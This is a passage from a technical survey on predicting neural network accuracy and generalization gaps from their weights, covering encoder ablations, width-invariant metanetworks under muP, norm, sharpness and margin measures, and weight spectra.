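The lead of Kozyra and Bronstein's encoder over other methods may depend on the amount of training data. When they used all 70 training architectures, including larger ones, their large encoder reached 0.78 and the best neural graph 0.70. This gap is smaller, but the test architectures also changed, so the extra training data may not be the only reason.

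The ablations use the small encoder and remove either global attention or the codes, which are labels for things like operation type and depth:

| Version | Similar size: τ | Error | Larger: τ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Without codes | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Without global attention | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 1.15 |
| Without either | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 1.40 |

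The codes hardly affect the error at similar sizes but reduce it considerably on larger networks. Global attention matters far more. Without it, the encoder ranks networks worse than the message-passing neural graph does, so its advantage seems to come mostly from attention, which the compact graph makes affordable. (Removing attention also shrinks the encoder from 73,000 weights to 56,000, which may explain some of the drop.)

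A meta-model could still get a high τ on this zoo by detecting the training recipe. The 12 networks of an architecture form 66 pairs, and 54 of these differ in the amount of training data. If more data always lowers the loss, a meta-model that recovers only the amount of data and orders the other 12 pairs at random has an expected τ of 54/66 ≈ 0.82, slightly above the large encoder's 0.80. The amount of data may well be detectable from the weights, because runs on few images probably overfit early, so their best checkpoint comes from an earlier stage of training. The comparison includes no baseline that is given the recipe.

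Layer statistics are also missing, although they beat a flat graph metanetwork on the unseen transformers in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*. Kozyra and Bronstein trained each meta-model with only one random seed and did not tune the competing methods extensively. They also note that the zoo covers one family of transformers, one dataset and one task, so transfer to other families is untested.

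### When weights reveal a dataset's difficulty

None of these encoders solves the problem of wrong accuracies on a new dataset, because the same weights can go with different accuracies. Take a classifier with a single weight w that receives x = 1 or x = −1 and gives label 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). In the data, the label is 1 for positive x and 0 for negative x with probability q, and the other way round otherwise. Any positive w gives an accuracy of q, and the loss is lowest at

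w = ln(q / (1 − q)).

Full training leads to w = 2.20 on an easy dataset with q = 0.9 and to w = 0.41 on a hard one with q = 0.6. If every run finishes, the weight determines the accuracy exactly. But a run on the easy dataset that stops early, at w = 0.41, has the same weight as the finished run on the hard dataset. Their accuracies are 90% and 60%, so any prediction from the weight alone is at least 15 points off for one of them.

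Real networks have many more weights, which may contain other signs of the dataset. Andreis and colleagues trained each encoder on all four collections of the Small CNN Zoo together and plotted its summaries of the networks. The neural functionals clearly separated the networks by dataset, so the weights must contain information about the dataset. A predictor fitted on one dataset can't learn to use such signs, because the dataset's difficulty is the same for all its training examples. Fitting it on many datasets might help if the new dataset leaves similar signs in the weights.

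### Adding information about the dataset

Another option is to give the meta-model examples from the dataset. *WeightCLIP* (Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues, 2026) maps networks and datasets into a shared space. One encoder, based on SANE, turns a network's weights into a sequence of vectors, and another turns a sample of images into a single vector. A contrastive loss pulls the weight vectors towards the vector of the network's training dataset and away from those of other datasets.

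Their main zoo has 10,000 checkpoints of one convolutional architecture. It covers 100 networks on each of 20 image datasets, with five consecutive checkpoints per network. A nearest-neighbour classifier identified a network's training dataset from its summary in 77% of cases without the contrastive loss and 98% with it. Both figures would be too high if a network's nearest neighbour could be another checkpoint from the same run. When given sample images from a familiar dataset, the system chose a network trained on that dataset first 95% of the time, compared with 10% without the contrastive loss.

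The results are weaker for new datasets. On six unseen datasets, the ResNet-18 version picked networks with an average accuracy of 26.3%, hardly better than the 25.8% of an earlier retrieval method. After one epoch of further training, the networks it picked reached 55.6%, compared with 43.2% for the earlier method. The initial accuracies are low partly because the networks' final layers don't match the new classes.

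Asefaw and colleagues use the shared space to find and generate networks, not to predict accuracy. A dataset-aware accuracy predictor would take both vectors as input. It would be most useful when the sample images have no labels, since with labels one could measure accuracy by running the network on them. Each of their zoos contains only one architecture. *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) removes that restriction by training an encoder on Hugging Face models with many architectures and datasets. However, these models are largely undocumented, so the dataset labels that WeightCLIP relies on would often be missing.

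## Tests on networks much wider than those used for training

Meta-models would save the most work on large networks, but large networks are the hardest to build a zoo from. For example, widening the classifiers in the Small CNN Zoo from 16 to 512 filters per layer would increase the number of weights in each classifier from 4,970 to about 4.7 million. Training the meta-model on narrow networks and then applying it to wide ones would take far less compute. This works only if the patterns that identify a good narrow network also identify a good wide one.

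### Layer statistics from 8 to 64 neurons

The first results were discouraging. Unterthiner and colleagues sorted their multilayer perceptrons by the width of the hidden layers, which gave about 2,500 networks per width and dataset. They then fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to the layer statistics of one width at a time. These are the values of Kendall's τ on new networks of each width:

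| Fitted at width | CIFAR-10: 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | SVHN: 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.924 | 0.757 | 0.651 | 0.555 | 0.905 | 0.805 | 0.715 | 0.627 |
| 16 | 0.759 | 0.939 | 0.758 | 0.653 | 0.772 | 0.917 | 0.798 | 0.719 |
| 32 | 0.624 | 0.742 | 0.925 | 0.787 | 0.720 | 0.809 | 0.925 | 0.801 |
| 64 | 0.559 | 0.655 | 0.771 | 0.942 | 0.702 | 0.752 | 0.801 | 0.924 |

On CIFAR-10, the forest fitted at width 8 ranks 96% of pairs correctly at that width, 88% at width 16 and 78% at width 64. A forest fitted at width 64 loses about as much accuracy when tested at width 8, so the drop is not simply due to wide networks being harder to rank. The same statistics probably mean different things at different widths. For example, wider layers usually start with smaller weights, so a variance typical of good networks at width 8 may be typical of bad ones at width 64.

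Graph metanetworks like that of Lim and colleagues can process networks of any width, but their design doesn't ensure sensible predictions at widths not seen in training. Ma and colleagues aimed to fix this.

### The same function at two widths

Their starting point is that networks of different widths can compute exactly the same function. Here is the two-neuron ReLU network from the beginning again, with two wider versions:

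| Version | Incoming weights | Biases | Outgoing weights | Output at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1 | −1, 4 | 3, 0.5 | 10 |
| Copied, outgoing weights halved | 2, 2, −1, −1 | −1, −1, 4, 4 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 10 |
| Copied, outgoing weights split unevenly | 2, 2, −1, −1 | −1, −1, 4, 4 | 3, 0, 0.5, 0 | 10 |

In the second row, the four neurons compute 3, 3, 2 and 2, and they contribute 4.5 + 4.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 10. Ma and colleagues call this duplication widening. In a deeper network, it copies each neuron of layer ℓ k_ℓ times, keeps the biases, and divides every weight by the number of copies of the neuron it comes from:

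W_ij^(ℓ) → W_ij^(ℓ) / k_(ℓ−1).

The trick works for any activation function. Researchers had already used it to initialize a wide network from a narrow one, but apparently not to design meta-models.

An ordinary graph metanetwork generally gives the first two networks in the table different predictions, although they have the same accuracy. Three changes prevent this:

1. *Rescale the weights.* The meta-model multiplies each weight by the number of neurons in the layer it comes from. The original outgoing weights become 2 · (3, 0.5) = (6, 1), and those in the second row become 4 · (1.5, 1.5, 0.25, 0.25) = (6, 6, 1, 1). Each copy now has the same value as its original.
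2. *Average the messages instead of adding them.* Suppose that the message along each edge is the square of its rescaled weight. The sum is 37 for the original and 74 for the wider network, but the mean is 18.5 for both.
3. *Average the hidden nodes of each layer in the readout.* A sum would count every copy. Each layer needs its own average because layers can widen by different factors. The inputs and outputs keep their number, so the readout can take them one by one.

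With these changes, all copies of a neuron have the same features as the original after every round of messages, so the meta-model makes the same prediction for the original and widened networks. The changes don't limit the meta-model at a fixed width, because the number of neurons is then a constant that its learned functions can account for. Ma and colleagues checked this on untrained meta-models. With all three changes, the outputs for a network and its widened version differed by less than 10⁻⁶, which is rounding error. Leaving out any one change raised the difference to between 0.0004 and 0.7.

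The first change, rescaling, could also improve predictions from layer statistics. After rescaling, duplication only repeats the numbers in a layer, so their mean, variance, minimum and maximum stay the same. Rescaled layer statistics would therefore be a natural baseline, but Ma and colleagues compare only graph metanetworks.

### Using weights only as multipliers

A wide network trained from scratch is not an exact copy of a narrow one. At best it computes a similar function, so a meta-model also has to give similar predictions for similar functions. The three changes don't ensure this.

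The last row of the table shows a problem. Copies of a neuron all have the same output, so only the total of their outgoing weights affects the network's output. But the rescaled weights in that row are (12, 0, 2, 0), and the mean of their squares is 37 instead of 18.5.

The meta-model's output can also depend strongly on weights that have little effect on the network's function. A weight matrix's effect on the function depends on its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If a layer has n inputs, n outputs and random weights with a standard deviation of 1/√n, its spectral norm is about 2 at any large width, because positive and negative terms mostly cancel. But the rescaled weights have a standard deviation of √n, which rises from 4 at width 16 to 23 at width 512, so a meta-model that squares each rescaled weight gets much larger values from the wider network.

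Ma and colleagues' solution is to let each weight act only as a multiplier. If h_j holds the features of sender j and A is a learned matrix, the average message to neuron i is

(1/n) Σ_j (n W_ij) A h_j = Σ_j W_ij A h_j.

The width n cancels, so all three networks in the table give 3Ah₁ + 0.5Ah₂ for the output neuron, where h₁ and h₂ are the features of the two original neurons. The weight matrices multiply the features just as they multiply activations in the input network, and the spectral norm limits how much this multiplication can change the result. Ma and colleagues prove that this matrix-product version is continuous in a spectral norm adjusted for width. If the weights of two networks are close in this norm, its predictions for them are also close, with a bound that doesn't depend on width.

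Another test of this used a network in which one layer's rescaled weights are all 1 or −1, in a pattern whose effect fades as the layer gets wider, and all other weights are zero. As the width grew from 16 to 256, the distance between the matrix-product version's outputs for this network and for an all-zero network shrank by a factor of 16. For the version with only the three changes, that distance stayed the same.

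The restriction could make a meta-model less expressive, because the meta-model can no longer apply a nonlinear function to a single weight. Ma and colleagues saw no loss of performance in their experiments. If messages also travel backwards through the network, the invariance holds only for some of the uneven splits.

### Two scaling rules

Whether a wide network resembles a narrow one also depends on how both were initialized and trained. A parameterization is a rule for how the starting weights and learning rates change with width. Ma and colleagues compare standard parameterization, the default in the software library PyTorch, with maximal-update parameterization, or μP. For hidden layers of width n and the Adam optimizer, the rules are:

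| Weights | Starting variance, standard | Starting variance, μP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | constant | constant | constant | constant |
| Between hidden layers | ∝ 1/n | ∝ 1/n | constant | ∝ 1/n |
| Last layer | ∝ 1/n | ∝ 1/n² | constant | ∝ 1/n |

Each entry has a free constant, so the two rules can match at one width and differ at others. When the width increases from 16 to 512, μP divides Adam's learning rate by 32 in every layer except the first, while the standard rule leaves it unchanged.

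μP is meant to make training proceed alike at every width, so that people can tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one. Ma and colleagues trained networks of different widths to store MNIST pictures. Under μP, they used the same base learning rate at every width, but under the standard rule, they had to lower it from 0.01 at width 24 to 0.0005 at width 1,024 to keep the pictures reasonably good.

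### From width 16 to width 512

For accuracy prediction, they trained classifiers with the layout of the Small CNN Zoo on grayscale CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They trained each meta-model on 8,000 networks of width 16 and chose its settings using only that width. They tested it on 1,000 new networks at each of ten widths from 16 to 512. The distribution of hyperparameters was the same at every width, and the two parameterizations coincided at width 16. The unmodified meta-models were ScaleGMN and graph metanetworks without scale symmetry.

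The first check used trained networks that had been widened by hand. The modified meta-models' scores stayed exactly constant in every case where the theory requires it, while the unmodified meta-models got much worse as the networks became wider.

The more realistic test uses wide networks trained from their own random starting weights. On both datasets, R² was lowest for the unmodified meta-models, higher for those with the three changes and highest for the matrix-product version. Every meta-model did much better on wide networks trained under μP than on those trained under the standard rule. Only the matrix-product version on μP networks kept a nearly constant R² up to width 512, 32 times the training width.

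Ma and colleagues plot R² at each width and give exact values for one comparison, ScaleGMN on μP-trained CIFAR-10 networks of width 512:

| Meta-model | Kendall's τ | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.761 | −1.450 |
| With the three changes | 0.756 | 0.714 |

The ranking is equally good in both rows, so here the changes only correct the predicted values. The unmodified meta-model reaches an R² of 0.682 if its predictions are shifted and scaled to best fit the true accuracies. In this case, the changes would not help someone who only needs to pick the best network from a set of wide ones.

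The failure is more severe on networks trained under the standard rule. At large widths, the graph metanetwork that passes messages only forwards, without scale symmetry, got both the accuracies and the ranking wrong, and the three changes did not fix this.

The largest increase in width comes from tests of identifying the digit or piece of clothing in a picture stored by a small network, rather than predicting a network's accuracy. On MNIST, the widths run from 24 to 1,024, a factor of about 42, and the matrix-product version's accuracy stays almost constant on μP networks.

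### Is it the weights or the recipe?

Wider networks tend to be more accurate than those in the training zoo, but the gap is smaller under μP, which explains part of its advantage. On CIFAR-10, the median accuracy rises by 15 percentage points between widths 16 and 512 under the standard rule, but by only 6 under μP. At width 512, 68% of the standard networks have accuracies within the range that covers the middle 98% of narrow networks, compared with 86% of the μP networks. A meta-model therefore has to extrapolate further on the standard networks, regardless of how much it can infer from their weights.

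The picture task has a similar problem. Under the standard rule, the share of Fashion-MNIST pictures that the networks store badly rises from 6% at width 32 to 20% at width 1,024, while under μP it falls from 5% to 3%. Ma and colleagues think the drop in the meta-models' accuracy is too large for this problem to explain fully.

μP networks are also easier to rank well without reading their weights, because the same settings tend to work well at every width. Ma and colleagues account for this in their baseline for τ, which ranks wide networks by the accuracies of narrow ones with the same settings. For R², they compare only with always predicting the mean. Under μP, adding a few points to a narrow network's accuracy might already give a decent estimate for a wide network with the same settings.

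### Two guarantees for very wide networks

Ma and colleagues also prove that errors at different widths converge under certain conditions. Let R_n be a meta-model's expected error on networks of width n, all trained by the same rule. Their theorems give conditions under which

sup_(m ≥ n) |R_n − R_m| → 0 as n → ∞.

The theorems imply that if the training width n is large enough, the error at every greater width m is almost the same as at n. They don't specify how large n has to be, so they guarantee nothing for a meta-model trained at width 16.

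The first theorem covers networks with one hidden layer. It represents each hidden neuron by a vector containing its incoming weights, its bias and n times its outgoing weights. Under μP, these vectors start as independent draws from a distribution that is the same at every width. The distribution changes during training, but it still doesn't depend on width, and the vectors continue to behave like draws from it. A wider network is therefore like a larger sample from the same population, so a meta-model that averages over neurons gets nearly the same result for both networks. The three changes are enough here because a network with one hidden layer has no matrix between hidden layers.

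This argument fails under standard parameterization, even before training starts. The last layer's weights have a standard deviation proportional to 1/√n, so multiplying them by n gives values that grow like √n. These values become 5.7 times larger between widths 16 and 512, whereas under μP they stay the same size. The networks therefore don't approach a common limit as width increases. The guarantee no longer applies to standard networks, though some meta-models could still work on them.

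For deeper networks, the comparison of weights fails even under μP. A random matrix between two hidden layers of width 2n has more than n large singular values. A matrix made by duplicating one of width n has at most n nonzero singular values, so the two can't be close in the spectral norm. Ma and colleagues therefore compare the meta-model's errors directly. The matrix-product version uses weights only in multiplications, so they can treat its calculation as a continuation of the training run and apply an existing theory of infinitely wide networks to both. This gives a second theorem, which holds for any fixed depth. They credit a generative AI tool with proposing the idea behind this theorem.

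Both theorems require that any change in the target or the error measure be at most proportional to the change in its inputs. Accuracy doesn't meet this condition, but the average probability of the correct class does. The first theorem also assumes an activation function with a continuous derivative, which rules out ReLU. The second also needs a target that a matrix-product metanetwork can represent exactly, or one that depends smoothly on the network's outputs for a fixed, finite set of inputs. Ma and colleagues regard the assumptions about training as technical conveniences that later work could probably relax. The proofs cover only multilayer perceptrons, so they don't apply to the experiments with convolutional networks.

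### Which wide networks qualify

The guarantees apply only if the wide networks have the same optimizer, training data and number of training steps as the narrow ones, with initialization and learning rates scaled according to μP. The other settings must come from the same distribution at every width. The narrow networks don't need special settings, because μP only defines how settings change between widths.

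These conditions exclude several common practices, such as training larger networks for longer, restarting a run that diverged, or stopping when the validation score stops improving. Depth must also stay the same. A network can gain layers without changing its function, but Ma and colleagues leave open whether equally simple changes to a metanetwork could make it invariant to the added layers.

Public models rarely meet these conditions. Their developers use different data, optimizers and training lengths, larger models usually have more layers as well as wider ones, and no single rule connects all their learning rates. A meta-model trained on small public models may therefore not work on large ones. Under standard parameterization, some meta-models failed even to rank wide networks whose data, depth and range of settings matched those of the narrow networks they were trained on.

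The method better suits an organisation that already tunes small networks under μP before training a large one, because those small runs could also serve as the model zoo. But the organisation would also know the settings of every run, so the meta-model would be worth using only if it gave better predictions about the large network than the small runs' accuracies do.

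## Predicting the generalization gap from norms, margins and sharpness

The meta-models so far have mostly predicted test accuracy. The generalization gap is harder to predict, and researchers have usually tried to do so with formulas from learning theory rather than fitted meta-models. The most successful formulas need the training data as well as the weights. Some that need only the weights rank networks moderately well overall but can fail badly when a particular setting changes.

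### Why the gap is harder than accuracy

An accuracy predictor can do well by recognising how well training went, but this doesn't help it predict the generalization gap when every network has learned its training set. For example, two networks with 100% training accuracy have gaps of 8 and 15 points if their test accuracies are 92% and 85%. The Small CNN Zoo contains almost no overfitting, so a predictor can learn little about the gap from it. In the zoos with varied settings, layer statistics and self-supervised encoders predicted the gap with an R² below 0.5.

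The gap also depends on which examples were in the training set. Suppose a classifier's single weight stores the most common training label, and 60% of all examples have label 1. After training on the labels 1, 1, 1, 1 or on 1, 1, 1, 0, the weight is 1 and the test accuracy is 60%. But the training accuracy is 100% in the first case, which gives a gap of 40 points, and 75% in the second, which gives a gap of 15 points. This ambiguity disappears if all networks have the same training accuracy, because ranking them by gap is then the same as ranking them by test error.

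### Norms, distances, sharpness and margins

A complexity measure is a number that should be larger for networks with larger gaps. Many such measures come from generalization bounds, which guarantee with high probability that

L ≤ L̂ + √(μ/m),

where L is the test error, L̂ the training error, μ the measure and m the number of training examples. For deep networks the guarantee is usually empty. With μ = 450,000 and m = 50,000, for example, it says that the error is at most 300%. Researchers therefore test whether a measure ranks networks correctly, and ignore its actual value.

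In this table, W_i holds the weights of layer i, and W_i⁰ holds their values before training:

| Measure | Formula | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | Σ ‖W_i‖_F² | Weights |
| Product of Frobenius norms | Π ‖W_i‖_F² | Weights |
| Product of spectral norms | Π ‖W_i‖₂² | Weights |
| Path norm | Σ_k f_k(1; w²) | Weights |
| Distance from initialization | Σ ‖W_i − W_i⁰‖_F² | Weights and starting weights |
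| Sharpness | 1/α² | Weights and training data |
| Output margin | 1/γ² | Weights and training data |

The squared Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F² is the sum of a layer's squared weights, and ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm. The path norm is the sum of the network's outputs when all its weights and biases are squared and its input is all ones. Sharpness is measured with α, the largest amount by which all the weights can change at once, in the most harmful direction, before the training error exceeds 10%. The margin of a training image is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and γ is the 10th percentile of these margins.

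Only some of these measures are invariant under rescaling. In the two-neuron ReLU network from the beginning, the squared incoming weights sum to 5 and the squared outgoing weights to 9.25, so the product of squared Frobenius norms is 46.25. Rescaling the first neuron by 10 raises this product to 136.3 without changing the function. The path norm stays at 49.25.

Some bounds, such as the spectral bound, combine several measures. The spectral bound multiplies the spectral norms together, includes the distance from initialization and divides by the squared margin, so computing it requires the trained weights, the initial weights and the training data.

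### Margins at several layers

Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, measured how far each training example lies from the point where the network would change its answer. If class i is correct and class j comes second, the distance is approximately

(f_i(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖₂.

For example, if the correct class leads by 4 and moving x by one unit can reduce the lead by at most 2, the distance is 2. x can be the image or the activations of a hidden layer. The team divided the distances by the spread of the layer's activations, which removes the effect of rescaling. They then summarised the distances at each of four layers with five numbers (the quartiles and two outer limits) and fitted a linear model to the logarithms of these 20 numbers.

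They tested the method on three collections: 216 convolutional networks and 216 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, and 324 ResNets trained on CIFAR-100. The second collection is the one that Unterthiner and colleagues later used for their transfer test. These are the R² scores for the gap on held-out networks:

| Input | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
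| Margins at four layers | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| The same without dividing by the spread | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Margins at the best single layer | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 |

A linear model using only output margins, scaled as in a spectral bound, scored 0.70 on the convolutional networks. But to get small gaps, the team used strong weight decay, which lowered some networks' training accuracy. Part of this score could therefore come from detecting networks that had failed to fit their training data.

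### Networks that differ only in their seed

The collections also contain near-duplicates. Jiang and colleagues trained three ResNets with different seeds for each setting, and did not keep the three together when they split the collection for testing. With a random 90/10 split, about 99% of the held-out ResNets have the same settings as at least one network used for fitting.

This leakage could let a predictor score highly without learning anything about why networks generalize. Unterthiner and colleagues found that the variance of the gap was about 10⁻⁵ between siblings and 10⁻³ across all networks. If a predictor only recognises a network's setting and repeats the gap of one sibling, its mean squared error is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, because both gaps vary. Its R² is then about 1 − (2 × 10⁻⁵)/10⁻³ = 0.98, which is higher than any score in the table.

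A linear model with 20 inputs can't store a separate gap for each of 72 settings, so leakage probably inflates the margin scores without fully explaining them. Leakage could inflate a more flexible predictor's scores further.

Researchers can still use a collection with repeated seeds if they put all networks with the same settings on the same side of the split. A stricter test would hold out every network with one value of a hyperparameter, such as the largest width. Unterthiner and colleagues suspect a similar shortcut in a 2019 study by Yak and colleagues, who trained networks with the same settings on several randomly generated versions of one artificial dataset. There, the split should keep networks with the same settings together across all versions.

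### Overall and conditional rankings

A fixed formula has nothing to fit, so repeated seeds can't help it. It can still get a good score for a bad reason, as these six invented networks show:

| Depth | Dropout rate | Gap (points) | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 24 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 20 | 60 |
| 4 | 0 | 17 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 14 | 40 |
| 8 | 0 | 11 | 10 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 9 | 20 |

The measure correctly orders all 12 pairs of networks with different depths but gets the three pairs with equal depth wrong, so Kendall's τ is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. When only the dropout rate varies, however, τ is −1 at every depth, so anyone who used the measure to choose a dropout rate would always choose the wrong one.

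Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, introduced a score, Ψ, that reveals this. For each hyperparameter, they group networks that differ only in that hyperparameter, compute τ within each group and average over the groups. Ψ is the mean of these averages over all hyperparameters. In the example, the average is 1 for depth and −1 for dropout, so Ψ is 0. In their collection of networks, a measure that captured only depth and otherwise guessed would get a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of 0.11.

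### Measures that rank networks backwards

Jiang and colleagues trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven hyperparameters (3⁷). They stopped each run when its training loss reached about 0.01. If they had stopped after a fixed number of epochs, the networks that trained faster would have fitted the data more closely, and the training loss alone could have predicted the gap.

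They tested more than 40 measures and repeated the experiment five times. The table gives average scores over the five runs, with positive values for measures that rank in the right direction:

| Measure | Only depth varies | Only dropout varies | Overall τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.91 | 0 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.91 | −0.72 | −0.56 | −0.49 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | −0.91 | −0.19 | −0.30 | 0.13 |
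| Frobenius norms, rebalanced | 0.91 | −0.19 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Sum of squared weights | 0.33 | −0.52 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Path norm | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Distance from initialization | 0.53 | −0.84 | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| True gap plus noise | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.49 |

(The noise in the last row has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.)

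Several measures rank the networks backwards. More dropout usually shrank the generalization gap, but it also came with larger norms and a greater distance from the starting weights. Deeper networks also had smaller gaps, but their extra layers increased the measures that multiply a term for each layer.

The rebalanced measure, d(Π ‖W_i‖_F²)^(1/d) for a network with d layers, shows how much the formula matters. Suppose one network has six layers with a squared norm of 100 each, and a deeper one has twelve layers with 20 each. From the first network to the second, the product of squared norms rises from 10¹² to about 4 × 10¹⁵, while the rebalanced measure falls from 600 to 240. The two formulas always rank networks of the same depth identically. Rebalancing raises τ from −0.30 to 0.42, so the weights contained useful information that the plain product combined badly.

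A similar problem may affect bounds that combine sharpness and norms, two of which had Ψ values of 0.360 and 0.398 in the 2019 study. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) therefore evaluates sharpness and complexity as a pair of numbers, without fixing in advance how to combine them.

A measure that ranks networks backwards could also be useful to a fitted meta-model, which can learn to reverse it. Jiang and colleagues scored how informative each measure was regardless of direction, and the spectral bound did very well, though mostly because it reveals a network's depth.

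The best measure in the table is sharpness measured with each weight's change limited in proportion to the weight's size. It orders about 74% of pairs correctly, compared with 71% for the rebalanced norms, which need no training data. But simple rules based on the training settings can also predict the gap well. When only dropout varies, the rule that more dropout means a smaller gap has a τ of 0.98, compared with 0.14 for sharpness. A meta-model that recovered the dropout rate from the weights could use the same rule.

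### The worst case

Ψ is still an average, so a measure that is always right for six hyperparameters and always wrong for the seventh has a Ψ of 5/7 ≈ 0.71. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) argue that a theory should be judged by its worst failure. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and compared pairs of settings that differ in only one of these: learning rate, width, depth, dataset or number of training examples. With ten seeds per setting, each comparison gives 100 pairs of networks. They discarded comparisons in which the generalization gaps differed too little to measure reliably, which left only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons of width.

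One study tested 24 measures in about 1.6 million rankings. Every measure ranked all the pairs wrongly in at least one comparison. Most measures ranked networks well when the number of training examples changed, although in small networks some measures based on Frobenius norms grew with more data, while the generalization gap usually shrinks. The measures did much worse when depth changed. One sharpness-based measure did well when depth rose from 3 to 4 layers but failed completely from 4 to 5. Most of its failures came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted heavily.

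Requiring a measure to succeed in every comparison is very strict, and someone who only wants to pick a good network may care more about the measure's average performance. But a measure that does well on average can still fail for the particular networks that person is choosing between. *Position* (2025) adds that small changes to training can reverse the trend of the path norm, one of the better weight-only measures in the 2019 study.

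### The 2020 competition

A NeurIPS competition in 2020 invited new measures for predicting generalization. Entrants submitted code that took a trained network and its training data and returned a number (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*). The organisers trained nearly all the networks to about 100% training accuracy and hid the optimizer from entrants.

They scored each measure by how much information it gives about which of two networks has the larger gap, once some of the hyperparameters are known. The score is the lowest value across different choices of known hyperparameters. *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020) reports it on a scale from 0 to 100. If the two networks are equally likely to have the larger gap, a measure that orders 77% of pairs correctly scores about 22. A measure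 that orders 77% incorrectly scores the same, because the score doesn't depend on whether the measure rises or falls with the gap.

Natekar and Sharma won with the product of two numbers, both computed from training images. The first is the Davies–Bouldin index, which measures the spread of each class's activations relative to the distance between classes. If two classes each have a spread of 1 and their centres are 4 apart, the ratio is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The second is the network's error on blends of two training images from the same class. A network that has memorised single images, or wrong labels, is more likely to misclassify the blends.

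They also submitted two measures based on margins. These are the scores on the four final tasks:

| Measure | Flowers | Pets | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class separation × error on blends | 44.0 | 12.6 | 9.2 | 25.9 |
| Margins on blended images | 11.5 | 22.0 | 1.5 | 20.8 |
| Margins on altered images | 8.7 | 12.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |

The winning measure averages 23 but is unreliable. On the two practice tasks, it scored 32.1 for SVHN networks and 0.0 for another set of CIFAR-10 networks. Sharpness scored 15.9 and 1.8 on the same tasks, and the product of spectral norms divided by the margin scored 5.1 and 1.5.

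The winning method tests the network on new images made from existing ones, which resembles evaluating it on a test set. *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) uses images from a generative model as a substitute test set. On the collections from the 2018 margin study, this approach predicted the generalization gap much better than the margin methods.

### What weights can show without data

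Recent work on the generalization gap still relies heavily on training data. For instance, *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (2025) compares each training example's gradient with the direction of the weights. *Leveraging weights signals* uses only the weights, and one version feeds them to a convolutional network as an image. But it predicts an agent's score in unseen environments, not the gap between that score and its training score.

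*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to use the training examples. According to a theorem in the paper, the gap in loss equals the average self-influence of the training examples, which is how the network's loss on an example would have changed if that example had been left out of training. The final weights alone do not identify those examples.

Even together, the weights and training data can't determine the gap for every conceivable dataset. Two datasets can share the same training images and labels, and a network can fit these perfectly but be right on all other images in the first dataset and wrong on all of them in the second. The gaps are then 0 and 100 points, but any measure based on the weights and the training set has the same value for both. If that value is used as an estimate of the gap, it must be at least 50 points off for one of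 the datasets. Measures work in practice because real datasets don't look like the second one.

Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate another weakness of norms with linear classifiers. Multiplying all of such a classifier's weights by ten makes its squared norm 100 times larger but changes none of its answers. The norm can therefore correlate with the generalization gap only because of how training sets the weights, and the correlation can disappear if someone changes them afterwards.

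These limits don't rule out predicting the gap with a meta-model fitted to one dataset. If the data distribution is fixed and all networks have the same training accuracy, the gap depends only on the weights, just as test accuracy does. The 2019 study tested fixed formulas, so its scores don't measure how well a meta-model could learn to predict the gap from the weights of the same 2,187 networks.

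## Spectra of weight matrices and the quality of public models

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from networks that researchers trained for the purpose. Martin and colleagues instead computed a few measures from the spectra of published models' weight matrices and compared them with the models' reported accuracies, without fitting a meta-model. The theory behind these measures, heavy-tailed self-regularization, predicts that better-trained layers have a larger share of very large eigenvalues. The measures rank models well within several families of image classifiers, but the evidence is weaker for language models and for collections that mix architectures.

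### From a weight matrix to its spectrum

Let W be a layer's weight matrix, with N rows and M columns. If N is smaller than M, the method swaps rows and columns first. It then computes the eigenvalues of the M × M matrix

X = WᵀW / N.

Each eigenvalue is a squared singular value of W, divided by N. In a convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters, Martin and colleagues analyse nine matrices, one for each position in the filter. They ignore the biases.

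Spectra contain information that layer statistics lack. The matrices A and B from the section on encoders have identical layer statistics, but the eigenvalues of WᵀW are about 155.9 and 0.1 for A, and 136.1 and 19.9 for B. Spectral measures respect permutation symmetry because reordering the neurons doesn't change the eigenvalues, but rescaling a single ReLU neuron does.

Random matrix theory describes what the spectrum looks like before training. If the entries of a large matrix are independent with variance 1, the eigenvalues of X lie between

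(1 − √(M/N))² and (1 + √(M/N))².

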